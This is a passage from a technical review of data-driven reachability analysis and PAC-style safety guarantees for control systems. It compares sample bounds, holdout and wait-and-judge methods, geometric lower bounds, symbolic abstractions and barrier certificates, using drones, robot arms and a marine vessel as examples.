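| Drone, two of six states | 14,587 runs | 6,000 runs | 35,000 runs |
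| Road traffic, two of six states | 70,307 runs | 10,000 runs | 30,000 runs |

For polynomials, PAC-Bayes reduces the number of runs by a factor of 2.4 to 7. The last column replaces the polynomials with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between two points. The resulting sets can be so flexible that no VC bound exists. Because of this extra flexibility, the kernel version needed more than twice as many runs for the drone as the VC bound requires for polynomials. The PAC-Bayes algorithms fix their threshold before sampling, so their estimates may be larger or smaller than the VC version's. The sample sizes alone do not show which method gives the better set.

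In the traffic example, the estimates from data can be compared with a model-based method. The model divides a road into six segments, and heavier traffic at the start never leads to lighter traffic later. This makes it easy to calculate the smallest box that is certain to contain every reachable state. The estimates from data were roughly a slanted parallelogram that filled only part of the box. The parallelogram fits closely and leaves out many states in the box that traffic may never reach, but it may miss up to 10% of runs.

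Even 11,000 runs is far more than a direct test requires. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, a finished set passes if none of 197 fresh runs fails. An engineer could use 10,000 runs to build the oscillator set, test it on 197 more and still need less data than the PAC-Bayes algorithm. A set as accurate as the one in the earlier experiment would pass this test more than 99% of the time. A bound calculated in advance is useful for planning and needs no second data set, but it is a poor estimate of how accurate the set will be.

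### The holdout experiments

Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, tried to get a better bound by examining the solution afterwards. They describe the set as a sum of a few bell-shaped functions and keep all points where the sum is above a threshold. An optimiser makes the bells as narrow as possible while keeping every sample inside. Following the wait-and-judge approach, they then remove one sample at a time, solve the problem again and count how many removals change the solution. If s of the N samples matter in this way, the bound is

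ε = 1 − ( δ / (N·C(N, s)) )^(1/(N − s)).

The method works with any number of samples and does not require the set to be convex, but with 3,000 samples it must solve about 3,000 additional optimisation problems.

A year later, Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the holdout method. Both had 3,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, but the holdout method used some of the samples only for testing:

| System | Training and test runs | Holdout ε | Holdout time | Wait-and-judge ε | Wait-and-judge time |
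|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 1,500 and 1,500 | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Drone | 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

The holdout sets were about the same size as the others, so the lower ε did not come from making them larger.

The difference in accuracy is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the wait-and-judge formula is old and loose. Its values of 0.035 and 0.051 correspond to roughly 12 and 22 samples that mattered. For the same counts, the sharper formula given earlier for Pick-to-Learn yields about 0.017 and 0.023. With a bound that tight, reusing the training data would lose little or no accuracy, though the difference in computing time would remain.

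Splitting the data involves a trade-off, which the oscillator results make clear:

| Training runs | Test runs | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 |

With only ten training runs, the set is too small, and the many test runs measure its high failure rate accurately. The set may be excellent when there are only ten test runs, but ε can't be below 0.874 even if none of them fail. Using 1,000 to 2,000 training runs works well, and the differences within that range are partly luck. Two failures in 1,500 tests gave an ε of 0.018, and a third would have raised it to 0.019.

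Strictly speaking, an engineer who tries several splits and reports the best one needs a union bound. Dietrich and colleagues tried nine splits for each system, which raises the total failure probability from one in a billion to at most nine in a billion. The correction hardly matters when δ is this small.

The holdout results also cast doubt on the failure rate reported in the 2024 paper, where only about 3 in 100,000 fresh points fell outside an oscillator set built from 1,000 samples. For the same kind of set, the holdout ε of 0.024 after 1,000 training runs corresponds to 13 failures in 2,000 tests, or 0.65%. The 2024 rate is therefore weak evidence for how loose the wait-and-judge bound is.

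Dietrich and colleagues also certified a reachable tube, which covers a whole time interval, for a simple linear system. They counted a run as a failure if it left the tube at any recorded time. With 138 failures in 1,500 test runs, the bound was 0.144. They did not try wait-and-judge, because recalculating the tube after each removal would have taken too long.

The holdout method works best when simulations are easy to run. If each run is a flight of a real aircraft, an engineer may not want to reserve half the flights for testing and may prefer methods that build and certify a set from the same data.

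### Random sets and kernel embeddings

Other methods also moved from asymptotic results to finite-sample ones. Lew and Pavone simulate runs from random starting states and take the convex hull of the end points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This set is random because the end points are, and random set theory describes how it behaves. According to *Data-driven reachability analysis of Lipschitz nonlinear systems via support vector data description* by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the original method had only asymptotic convergence results. Lew, Pavone and co-authors later added finite-sample bounds.

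A simple covering argument illustrates how such a bound can work. Suppose m small balls of radius r cover all the allowed starting states, and a random starting state falls in any given ball with probability at least q. The probability that N runs miss at least one ball is at most

m(1 − q)ᴺ.

If at least one run starts in every ball, every reachable state is within 2rL of some end point, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how far apart two nearby starting states can end up. The convex hull of the end points, widened by 2rL, then contains the reachable set. This guarantee has a failure probability δ but no ε, and the engineer has to know L and q. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

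Wang and colleagues map the end points into a space of p features, such as monomials, and find the smallest sphere around them. At most p + 1 points determine the corresponding sphere for the true reachable set, so the samples only have to come close to those points, not cover the whole set. When suitably enlarged, the sphere around the samples contains the entire reachable set with high probability.

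However, their theorem requires a sampled run to match both the starting state and the disturbance at every step of each critical run. If each match has probability ε, a match over T steps has probability ε^(T+1). In their example, which has 21 features and 10 steps, the theorem requires ε to be at most 1/22, so 95% confidence would take more than 10¹⁵ runs. The experiment produced plausible sets, but it used only 10,000 runs, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

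Kernel embeddings can be used to estimate how likely the system is to stay safe from a given starting state. The engineer records many transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. To predict what happens from a new state, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the recorded transitions, giving more weight to those that began in similar conditions. It then works backwards from the final time to calculate the probability of staying safe, using only matrix operations. Researchers have also derived finite-sample bounds for these probabilities. The bounds vary with the state and input and are tighter where the engineer has more data. They apply to individual starting states rather than to an average over all runs, but like the Gaussian-process bounds, they depend on how smoothly the system behaves.

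### Neural networks and diffusion models

When engineers have equations for a system, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can solve a partial differential equation on a grid to calculate which states are safe even under the worst disturbance. Three vehicles, each with two position coordinates and a heading, have nine state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10¹⁸ points. DeepReach instead trains a neural network to approximate the solution, which makes such problems tractable but removes the safety guarantee.

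Lin and Bansal restore a probabilistic guarantee with the simulated tests described earlier. They apply their methods to the three-vehicle problem and to landing a rocket while avoiding no-go zones. The methods tolerate some failures, since one badly classified state would otherwise force the engineer to discard much of the safe region. The methods also use the pattern of the network's errors to recover more of that region.

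A Hamilton–Jacobi proof covers every allowed disturbance, including one chosen by an intelligent opponent. The PAC guarantee is weaker in this respect because a simulation has to use a particular rule for choosing the disturbance. If that rule also comes from the network, the guarantee applies only to the disturbances the rule produces, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) trains a diffusion model to predict the random noise added to simulated states. The model's prediction error tends to be low for states like those in its training data and high for others, so the estimated reachable set at each time contains all states whose error is below a threshold.

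The paper chooses the threshold with Learn Then Test, a method that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis. In the simplest version, the engineer starts with a very loose threshold and uses fresh runs to test whether its violation probability exceeds ε. If the binomial calculation rules this out at level δ, the engineer tests a slightly tighter threshold, and stops at the first one that fails. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the engineer need not divide δ among the thresholds. With 1,000 test runs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a threshold passes if at most 20 runs fall outside the set, the same number that conformal prediction with a PAC guarantee allows. The guarantee comes entirely from the fresh runs, though the diffusion model affects how closely the set fits.

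*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) addresses the case where those runs require a lot of resources. Ordinary Pick-to-Learn needs the outcome of every sample in advance to find the worst violation. The active version predicts where the set's error is largest, samples there and updates the set after each result. It uses conformal prediction to account for possibly missing the worst case. In simulations, it balanced the number of samples, the strength of the guarantee and the accuracy of the set better than the alternatives did.

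## Can a small missed probability hide a large missed region?

A PAC bound limits the probability that a run ends outside the estimated set, but not how far outside it ends. This is a serious problem in control, because a single reachable state beyond a wall makes a crash possible, however rarely the system gets there. Under extra assumptions, an engineer can also bound the distance, but the number of samples needed usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

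### A disc with a spike

Suppose a drone's end points are uniformly distributed over a flat region made up of a disc and a thin spike that points at a wall. The disc has a radius of 1 metre. The spike is 2 metres long and 3 millimetres wide at its base, so about one run in 1,050 ends in it. There is a 39% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs ends in the spike. If an engineer then uses the disc as the estimate of the reachable set, the estimate's violation probability is below 0.1%, but the tip of the spike is 2 metres outside it.

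The Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the reachable set is therefore 2 metres. If the spike were ten times thinner, the missed probability would fall by a factor of ten, but the distance would stay the same.

An estimate can also miss a large probability while staying close to every reachable state. For example, the set of end points from earlier runs has a violation probability of 1, because a new run almost never ends exactly where an earlier one did. Yet every reachable state may be near one of those end points. If the largest distance from a reachable state to its nearest end point is r, then balls of radius r around the end points together contain the whole reachable set.

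Asymptotic results on set convergence address this geometric goal. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) proved that the convex hull of the sampled end points converges to the convex hull of the reachable set, provided that an end point has a positive probability of landing in any open region that overlaps the reachable set. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) weakened the condition on the sampling and added a margin around the hull that can shrink as the sample grows.

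The spike satisfies Lew and Pavone's condition, so the hull eventually reaches the spike's tip. But these limit theorems do not give the error after a given number of runs. Coming within 10 centimetres of the tip with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million runs, and a spike ten times thinner would take ten times as many. The engineer could calculate these numbers only if they already knew the spike's shape.

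### How large a rare violation can be

Dietrich and colleagues prove a short lemma about the size of rare violations. Let x be a point in the unit ball in d dimensions, and let the safety constraint be h(x) ≤ 0, so that a positive h measures the size of the violation. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, so moving x by a distance s changes h by at most Ls. Even if the constraint fails on only a fraction ε of the ball, the violation can be as large as

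L·ε^(1/d).

The proof constructs such a function, a cone of height m:

h(x) = m − L‖x‖.

The function equals m at the centre and is positive only within a distance m/L of the centre. This inner ball takes up a fraction (m/L)ᵈ of the whole ball's volume. Setting this fraction equal to ε gives m = L·ε^(1/d).

With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and d = 6, the violation can reach about 0.32, because a six-dimensional ball with almost a third of the unit ball's radius has only a thousandth of its volume. A cone centred on the edge of the unit ball can reach a height of at least 0.35, because more than half of its base lies outside the ball.

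The table shows how the height of the central cone depends on the dimension, and the ε required to reduce that height to 0.1. The last column is the number of failure-free tests that certify this ε with 95% confidence.

| Dimension d | Height at ε = 0.001 | ε for a height of 0.1 | Tests for that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2,996 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
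| 12 | 0.56 | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion |

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives a general method for converting a violation probability into a maximum violation. If a constraint with Lipschitz constant L fails by more than Ls at one point, it fails everywhere within a distance s of that point. So if the violation probability is at most ε and every neighbourhood of radius s has probability above ε, no violation can exceed Ls. In d dimensions, the probability of such a neighbourhood is of the order of sᵈ, so the bound on the violation again scales as ε^(1/d).

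Real constraints are often less sharply peaked than a cone. In one of the paper's examples, a design (x₁, x₂) must satisfy x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ ≤ 1 for every angle θ. With ε = 0.001, the general method gives an upper bound of 0.0044 on the violation. The largest possible violation is about 0.000005, because the left side changes very little near its maximum.

Another example from the same paper shows that sampling may never remove a violation completely. In a version with a drone, an engineer wants to hang a net as high as possible without the drone touching it. The drone's lowest height during a run can be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and scenario optimisation puts the net at the lowest height in the sample. If the heights have a continuous distribution, the drone could still fly slightly lower than it did in the sample, so the net is too high with probability 1, however many runs are sampled.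 But after 1,000 runs with uniformly distributed heights, it is too high by only about a millimetre on average.

### When coverage gives geometric accuracy

Liu and colleagues set out three conditions under which a small missed probability does imply a small missed distance:

- Every point of the starting set lies in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, which excludes spikes and sharp corners.
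- The dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, so two runs that start a distance s apart are at most e^(LT)·s apart after time T.
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density throughout the starting set.

Now take any reachable state y and the starting state x that leads to it. Every run that starts within e^(−LT)·r of x ends within r of y. By the first condition, the part of this neighbourhood inside the starting set contains a ball of half the radius. If the starting set has n dimensions and the same volume as a ball of radius R, the probability that a run ends within r of y is at least

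ρ·( r / (2R·e^(LT)) )ⁿ.

If an estimate contains no point within r of some reachable state, its violation probability is at least this large. A PAC guarantee with a smaller ε therefore ensures that every reachable state is within r of the estimate. For n = 6, R = 1, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and ρ = 1, ε must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Certifying a finished set at that level with 99% confidence would take about 119 billion failure-free tests.

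Liu and colleagues also calculate how many random runs are enough for the end points themselves to come within r of every reachable state. In the same case, their bound is about 61 trillion runs. To limit the Hausdorff distance, the engineer must also keep the estimate from extending far beyond the reachable set. A convex hull can fail this requirement with any amount of data, because it fills in holes and gaps.

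### A lower bound for every estimator

A cruder proof than necessary could explain part of such a large number. Liu and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. If an estimator uses only i.i.d. end points and N is below

( e^(nLT)·Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹·rⁿ) ) · ln(1/(2δ)),

then for some system that meets the three conditions, its Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. With the figures above and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 12.3 million samples. (The theorem applies in this case if r₀ is between about 0.083 and 0.25.) Each additional state variable multiplies the number by 13.6, and doubling the time horizon multiplies it by about 400.

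The proof uses two ball-shaped starting sets, each with a small hole in a different place. The dynamics stretch the holes until their radius is just over 2r, so no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. The engineer can tell the two systems apart only if a run starts where one of them has its hole, which has about a one in 6.3 million chance of happening on each run.

This does not rule out sampling in practice. At the speed of the earlier drone simulation, about 414 runs a second, 12.3 million runs would take about eight hours. Overlooking a hole also does not compromise safety, because filling in both holes gives a set that is too large but contains every reachable state.

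*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives a lower bound that is more relevant to safety. The bound allows the starting set to have corners, provided that the set fills at least a fraction κ of every small ball centred on one of its points. At the corner of a six-dimensional box, such as the drone's range of starting states, κ is 1/64. The two hard cases now differ in a thin tip. Without samples from the tip, an engineer must either include it, though the system may never reach it, or risk leaving out reachable states.

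With κ = 1/64, the lower bound rises to about 789 million samples, or 22 days at the same speed. The upper bound is still 61 trillion, which would take more than 4,000 years. The number of samples needed for the worst system lies between these bounds.

Many systems are easier than the worst one. The follow-up paper replaces L with a constant μ that is negative when nearby runs converge. If μT is −1 instead of 1, the upper bound for a box-shaped starting set falls from 61 trillion to about 250 million. In a simulated system that spirals inwards, the error shrank to 13% of its initial value over two units of time, whereas a bound based on L would have allowed 3,800-fold growth.

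### The robot arm

Liu and colleagues also used simulated robot arms with two, three and four links to measure the effect of dimension. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. Each run lasted one second, and the estimate was the convex hull of up to 3,000 end points.

They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, a method from Lew and Pavone that looks for extreme end points. It calculates the centre and spread of the end points found so far, shifts the starting states in directions that should send their end points further out, and simulates again. The follow-up paper repeated the comparison with a simpler rule for the shifts and a box with sharp corners as the starting set. From the error curves they fitted, one can calculate how many times more runs it takes to halve the error:

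| State variables | Uniform, first study | Adversarial, first study | Uniform, repeat | Adversarial, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 | 25 | 19 |

With 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error for the three arms by 39%, 36% and 31% in the first study, and by 59%, 21% and 13% in the repeat. With 100 runs or fewer, errors in the repeat were 1% to 17% larger than under uniform sampling, because half the runs used shifted copies of the same starting states. Even with adversarial sampling, the number of runs needed to halve the error rose with dimension.

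The lower bound does not cover adversarial sampling, because each of its runs depends on earlier ones. A better adaptive method might therefore avoid the exponential growth, and these experiments on three arms cannot rule that out.

### Is it worth removing the probability?

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) states that PAC guarantees cannot exclude rare but critical violations, and that this may be unacceptable in practice. The survey describes an alternative that uses a Lipschitz constant L and a grid of starting states. If every allowed starting state is within a distance s of a tested one, and every tested run clears the wall by at least Ls, then no run can hit the wall. For a deterministic system, this removes both ε and δ. If the engineer draws the starting states at random instead, a similar argument removes ε but leaves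 δ.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the number of variables. Suppose the engineer rescales the drone's six starting values to run from 0 to 1 and knows that the clearance changes by at most 2 metres per unit of distance between starting states. If the smallest observed clearance is 10 centimetres, proving safety requires every starting state to be within 0.05 of a tested one. A simple grid with 25 values per variable does this in 244 million runs, which would take about a week at the earlier speed. Including the two uncertain inputs, with the same limit on how fast the clearance changes, raises the number to 500 billion runs and the time to 38 years.

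Dietrich and colleagues accept that a guarantee with two layers of probability is harder to interpret and less certain than a conventional proof. But they argue that removing the layers is rarely worthwhile when sampling is acceptable. If only a Lipschitz constant is known, removing them takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension, and an engineer who knows such a constant can often compute a conventional set that is certain to contain every reachable state. They also argue that removing one layer takes about as much data and knowledge as removing both, so there is little reason to remove only one.

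That last point is strongest when the engineer can choose the starting states, as in a simulator. With a fixed record of random flights, the engineer can't use a grid, and removing only ε may be the best option.

The exponential data requirement also comes from knowing nothing about the system beyond its smoothness. For a linear system with six states and two inputs, as few as eight noise-free steps can determine the dynamics exactly, if the inputs vary enough. The engineer can then use an ordinary proof. This supports the claim that strong side information makes the PAC bound unnecessary, but it also means that certainty doesn't always require much data.

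Whether the remaining ε is tolerable depends on how the test runs were sampled. If they have the same distribution as real flights, the engineer can test directly for collisions, and ε then bounds the accident rate. But if the engineer chose the sampling distribution for convenience, real flights may reach the missed region far more often than simulated ones, and the region's distance can then matter more than its probability in the simulator.

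## How do one-step bounds extend to a whole run?

A one-step bound limits the probability of an error in a single step, but the probability of at least one error grows over a run. Suppose a learned model of a drone has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step. Over 100 steps, the union bound adds these limits up to 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even if the errors were independent, the probability of at least one could be up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% requires a limit of about 0.01% per step.

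With δ = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 138,000 one-step tests without an error. The engineer could instead simulate 1,375 complete runs of 100 steps and count each run as one sample. This takes about the same amount of simulation and gives the 1% limit directly, however errors at different steps are related. But the result applies only to the controller used in those runs and only to the first 100 steps, so a different controller or a longer flight would require new simulations.

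Adding up one-step bounds is also valid only if each bound holds for the states the drone actually visits. Suppose the model is wrong only in the 1% of states closest to hovering. A 1% error bound is then correct for uniformly sampled states, but every run in which the drone settles into a hover contains errors.

### Learning a finite model

Devonport and colleagues face both problems in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, the paper that contains the 2021 argument for PAC bounds. They want to control a system with unknown dynamics by first replacing it with a symbolic abstraction, a model with finitely many states that a computer can search exhaustively. The method has five steps:

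1. Divide the state space into cells and choose a finite set of inputs.
2. For each cell and each input, draw N random states from the cell and simulate one step from each.
3. List every cell that at least one of these steps reached as a possible successor.
4. Search the finite model for a controller that completes the task whichever listed successor occurs.
5. Run the real system by looking up its current cell at each step and applying the input that the controller prescribes there.

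An alternating simulation relation normally justifies the last step. It requires that, from every state in a cell and for every input the model allows, the real system moves to a cell the model lists as a possible successor. It is called alternating because the controller picks an input and the system then determines the successor. If the relation holds, the controller is designed to handle every transition the real system can make.

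Samples cannot establish this for every state in a cell, so Devonport and colleagues define a PAC version for a random state. With confidence 1 − δ for all cells and inputs together, the successor of a state drawn at random from the cell is on the list with probability at least 1 − ε. For n cells and u inputs, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(n·u/δ))

samples per cell and input. The first term comes from a union bound over all 2ⁿ combinations of cells that could form a successor list. The second appears because the engineer divides δ equally among the n·u pairs of a cell and an input.

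With 10,000 cells, 10 inputs and δ = 10⁻⁶, each of the 100,000 cell-input pairs gets a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹. Dividing δ this way adds only ln(100,000), or about 11.5, to the expression in brackets, where the possible successor lists already account for 6,931. High confidence in all 100,000 statements at once therefore takes few extra samples per pair. Accuracy takes many more, because the number of samples per pair is proportional to 1/ε and the engineer has to repeat the sampling for every pair. With ε = 0.1, each pair needs about 69,600 samples, or about 7 billion in total. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the total to 70 billion.

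The sample size comes from the paper's Proposition 1, which is false as stated. According to Proposition 1, for a finite list of C candidate sets, ln(C/δ)/ε samples are enough for every candidate's observed miss rate to be within ε of its true miss rate with probability at least 1 − δ. A single candidate with a true miss rate of 50% is a counterexample. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives 300 samples, but with 300 samples the observed rate is within one percentage point of the true rate only about 31% of the time, not 95%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid two-sided bound, which requires 18,445 samples.

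The faster 1/ε rate is correct for candidates that miss no samples, and Devonport and colleagues apply the proposition only to those. Each successor list contains every cell that a sample reached, so its observed miss rate is zero and the guarantee for the abstraction holds. The error would matter if an engineer dropped rarely reached cells to shorten the lists.

### The vessel experiment

Devonport and colleagues tested the method on a simulated marine vessel that had to reach a docking area within two minutes while avoiding two obstacles. They divided each of the vessel's three state variables (two position coordinates and a heading) into 15 intervals, which gave 3,375 cells. With 64 inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound required 23,655 samples for each cell and input, or about 5.1 billion in total. Building the model took 18 hours and finding the controller took four minutes. The controller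 covered more than 92% of the state space, and both trajectories shown in the paper reach the dock safely.

The guarantee for the whole task is much weaker than these results suggest. The vessel chooses a new input every five seconds, so two minutes is 24 steps. The paper's theorem gives a success probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ over m steps. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is only about 8% for 24 steps. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 0.0004, and building the model at the same speed would take about six months.

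Many of these samples are needed because any combination of the 3,375 cells is allowed to be a successor list. Devonport and colleagues point out that further knowledge of the system could reduce the number of combinations. The table shows how many fewer samples the engineer would need if they knew 27 cells that must contain all successors, or if they tested finished lists on fresh samples.

| Method | Samples per cell and input, ε = 0.1 | For 99% over 24 steps |
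|---|---|---|
| Any combination of 3,375 cells | 23,655 | 5.6 million |
| 27 possible successors known in advance | 449 | 107,000 |
| Fresh test of a finished list, no misses | 248 | 62,000 |

The fresh tests are in addition to the samples used to build the lists.

The vessel's lists were probably much better than the bound implies. If the successors of a cell fall in at most 27 cells, the average probability of missing one after 23,655 samples is at most about 0.04%, which is close to the per-step level required for 99% over 24 steps.

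However, the theorem's probability treats the state at each step as a fresh random draw from the current cell, as in the sampling. Where a real vessel enters a cell depends on its last step. If the learned list is wrong for 10% of a cell and the controller always steers the vessel into that part, the vessel makes an unlisted move every time, and the (1 − ε)ᵐ formula does not describe the run.

### Finite models from whole trajectories

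Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) argue in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Verification of Linear Systems* that one-step samples support only one-step guarantees, and they cite the vessel paper as an example of one-step sampling. They instead build a finite model from complete trajectories. Each trajectory starts from a random state, and the engineer records only which region the system is in at each step. Every short sequence of regions that occurs in the data becomes a state of the model. With sequences of length three, the model can move from ABC to BCD because the last two regions of ABC match the first two of BCD.

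A new trajectory counts as a violation if it contains a sequence that is not in the data. Scenario theory bounds the probability of a violation using the number of trajectories needed to reproduce the full collection of sequences. Since each trajectory is a single sample, the bound already covers all its steps.

Coppola and colleagues tested this on a stable linear system with two state variables and 81 regions. From 100,000 trajectories of nine steps, they collected 454 sequences of length three and obtained ε = 0.00354 with δ = 10⁻¹². About six of a million further trajectories contained a sequence not among the 454.

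The bound can also cover all time if the engineer knows roughly how fast the system settles. In this example, every trajectory has settled into the central region after ten steps, so no new sequences can appear later. The nine-step data cover sequences that begin within the first six steps, which leaves four steps to account for. The engineer also knows that going back one step enlarges a set of states by a factor of at most 2. Starting states that first produce an unseen sequence in those four steps are therefore at most 2⁴ = 16 times as probable as those that produce one earlier. Adding the two groups gives a bound for all time of (1 + 16) × 0.00354, or about 6%. In another million simulated trajectories, the observed rate was 0.025%.

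This model helps to verify a system that already has a controller or needs none, whereas the vessel's one-step model let the engineer design a controller afterwards. The difference matters because the vessel has 64²⁴ (about 10⁴³) possible input sequences in two minutes, too many to sample trajectories for each. *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Coppola, 2026) extends the trajectory approach to controller design, but again needs some prior knowledge of the system to go beyond the length of the sampled trajectories.

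### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove that a system stays safe without anyone calculating where it goes. It is a function h of the state that is zero or negative everywhere outside the safe set and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ·h(current state)

for every safe state and every possible disturbance, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h is positive now, it is still positive after the next step, so the system must still be in the safe set. The same argument then applies to the step after that, and so on forever.

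In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows the system's equations but has only samples of the disturbance, such as recorded gusts. They search for a polynomial h that satisfies the inequality at every safe state for each sampled disturbance. Since h is linear in its coefficients, this is a convex scenario program, and the simple scenario bound from earlier gives the sample size. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so the bound requires 4,382 sampled disturbances for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

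With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance then satisfies the inequality at all safe states at once with probability at least 1 − ε. The disturbances are independent and have the same distribution at every step, wherever the system is, so a system that starts with h above zero stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Unlike the vessel's guarantee, this one still holds if the system keeps returning to the same few states.

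In one example where the safe set is a disc, a worst-case calculation over all possible disturbances certified 45% of the disc as safe permanently and with certainty. The sampled version certified 65% with ε = 0.01, which guarantees five safe steps with probability 95%. Over 100 steps, that probability falls to 37%. Guaranteeing 100 safe steps with probability 99% would take about 438,000 sampled disturbances, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation. With ε = 0.01, solving the optimisation already took seven and a half minutes.

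### One state or all states

Wu and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the VC bound. It covers more general functions h, including ones that are not linear in their coefficients, but its quantifiers are in a weaker order:

- Scenario bound: with confidence 1 − δ, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ε at every state.
- VC bound: for every state, with confidence 1 − δ, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ε at that state.

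Suppose there are 1,000 states and δ is 0.001. The second guarantee then gives 99.9% confidence at any state chosen in advance. Even so, every data set could produce a certificate that fails at one state, provided that state is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and a run might reach it. In the example with 15 coefficients, the VC bound requires about 66,000 disturbances, 15 times as many as the scenario bound.

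Wu and colleagues state the VC result for a single step and leave longer runs to future work. A simple argument does extend it to a run from one fixed starting state. The states that the run visits depend on new disturbances, not on the data behind the certificate. Averaged over data sets, the probability of visiting a flawed state within k steps is therefore at most kδ. By Markov's inequality, this probability is at most √(kδ) for all but a fraction √(kδ) of data sets. For the other data sets, a run that starts with h above zero stays safe with probability at least

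1 − kε − √(kδ).

With k = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the probability bound for the whole run is about 95%, with confidence 99.99%. The argument fails if the engineer used the same data to tune the controller, because the visited states would then depend on the data.

A second kind of certificate, the stochastic barrier function, has to satisfy its condition only on average over the disturbances. The function is at least 0 in the safe set and at least 1 outside it, and its expected value rises by at most λ per step. Starting from a state x, the system then stays safe for k steps with probability at least

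1 − h(x) − kλ.

When the disturbance distribution is unknown, Wu and colleagues replace the expected value with a sample average plus a safety margin τ. In the disc example, τ = 0.01 raised λ from 0.0007 to 0.0107. They prove the sampled version only for one step, because its confidence level applies to one state at a time. Even if that confidence level held for all states at once, kλ would be 1.07 after 100 steps and the bound would be useless. With a known distribution, kλ would be 0.07. Making τ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

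The proofs of several earlier data-driven barrier certificates apply Chebyshev's inequality, which covers one function fixed in advance, to a function chosen with the same data. Wu and colleagues also say that this step needs additional justification.

### Safety without a time limit

The bound (1 − ε)ᵏ approaches zero as k grows, however small ε is. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) avoids this by using probability only for the first part of a run. For the rest, it relies on a robust invariant set, a region that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of.

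A system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if its safe set contains a region that disturbances cannot drive it out of. Without such a region, some short series of disturbances would drive the system out of the safe set from any state, and in an endless run such a series eventually occurs. This theorem assumes that the disturbances stay within a known range and can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. If disturbances have no limit, as in a scalar system with normally distributed noise, the system eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

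The engineer first computes a robust invariant set from the equations and the known range of disturbances. They then use sampled disturbances to certify that the system reaches this set without leaving the safe set on the way. For this they need a function h that grows by a factor γ greater than 1 at each step outside the invariant set. Since h cannot exceed its maximum H there, a system that starts with h = β must arrive within

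K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1

steps, if every disturbance satisfies the growth condition. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, where K depends on the starting state and not on the length of the run.

In one example, the largest robust invariant set fills 10% of the safe disc, and a worst-case calculation could not certify any states outside it. With ε = 0.03, the new method certified 87% of the disc, but its guarantee is weaker for states further from the invariant set. The guarantee is 97% for states one step away and 63% for those 15 steps away, and it falls below 50% in part of the certified region. One state two steps away has a guarantee of 94% for all time, while the finite-time method guarantees about 5% after 100 steps.

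In all nine examples, the method certified a larger region at the 80% level than the worst-case methods. In a system with six variables, the region grew from 6.5% of the safe set to 19%. But the part of the guarantee that holds for all time comes entirely from the equations and the assumed range of disturbances. If a gust exceeds that range, the system can leave the invariant set, and the samples offer no protection.

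### From reachable sets to temporal logic

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events. For example, a drone might have to stay at or below 1.5 metres throughout its flight and above 0.85 metres after the first second. Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for behaviour over time. STL assigns each trajectory a number called robustness, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement. For "always below 1.5 metres", robustness is 1.5 minus the greatest height reached.

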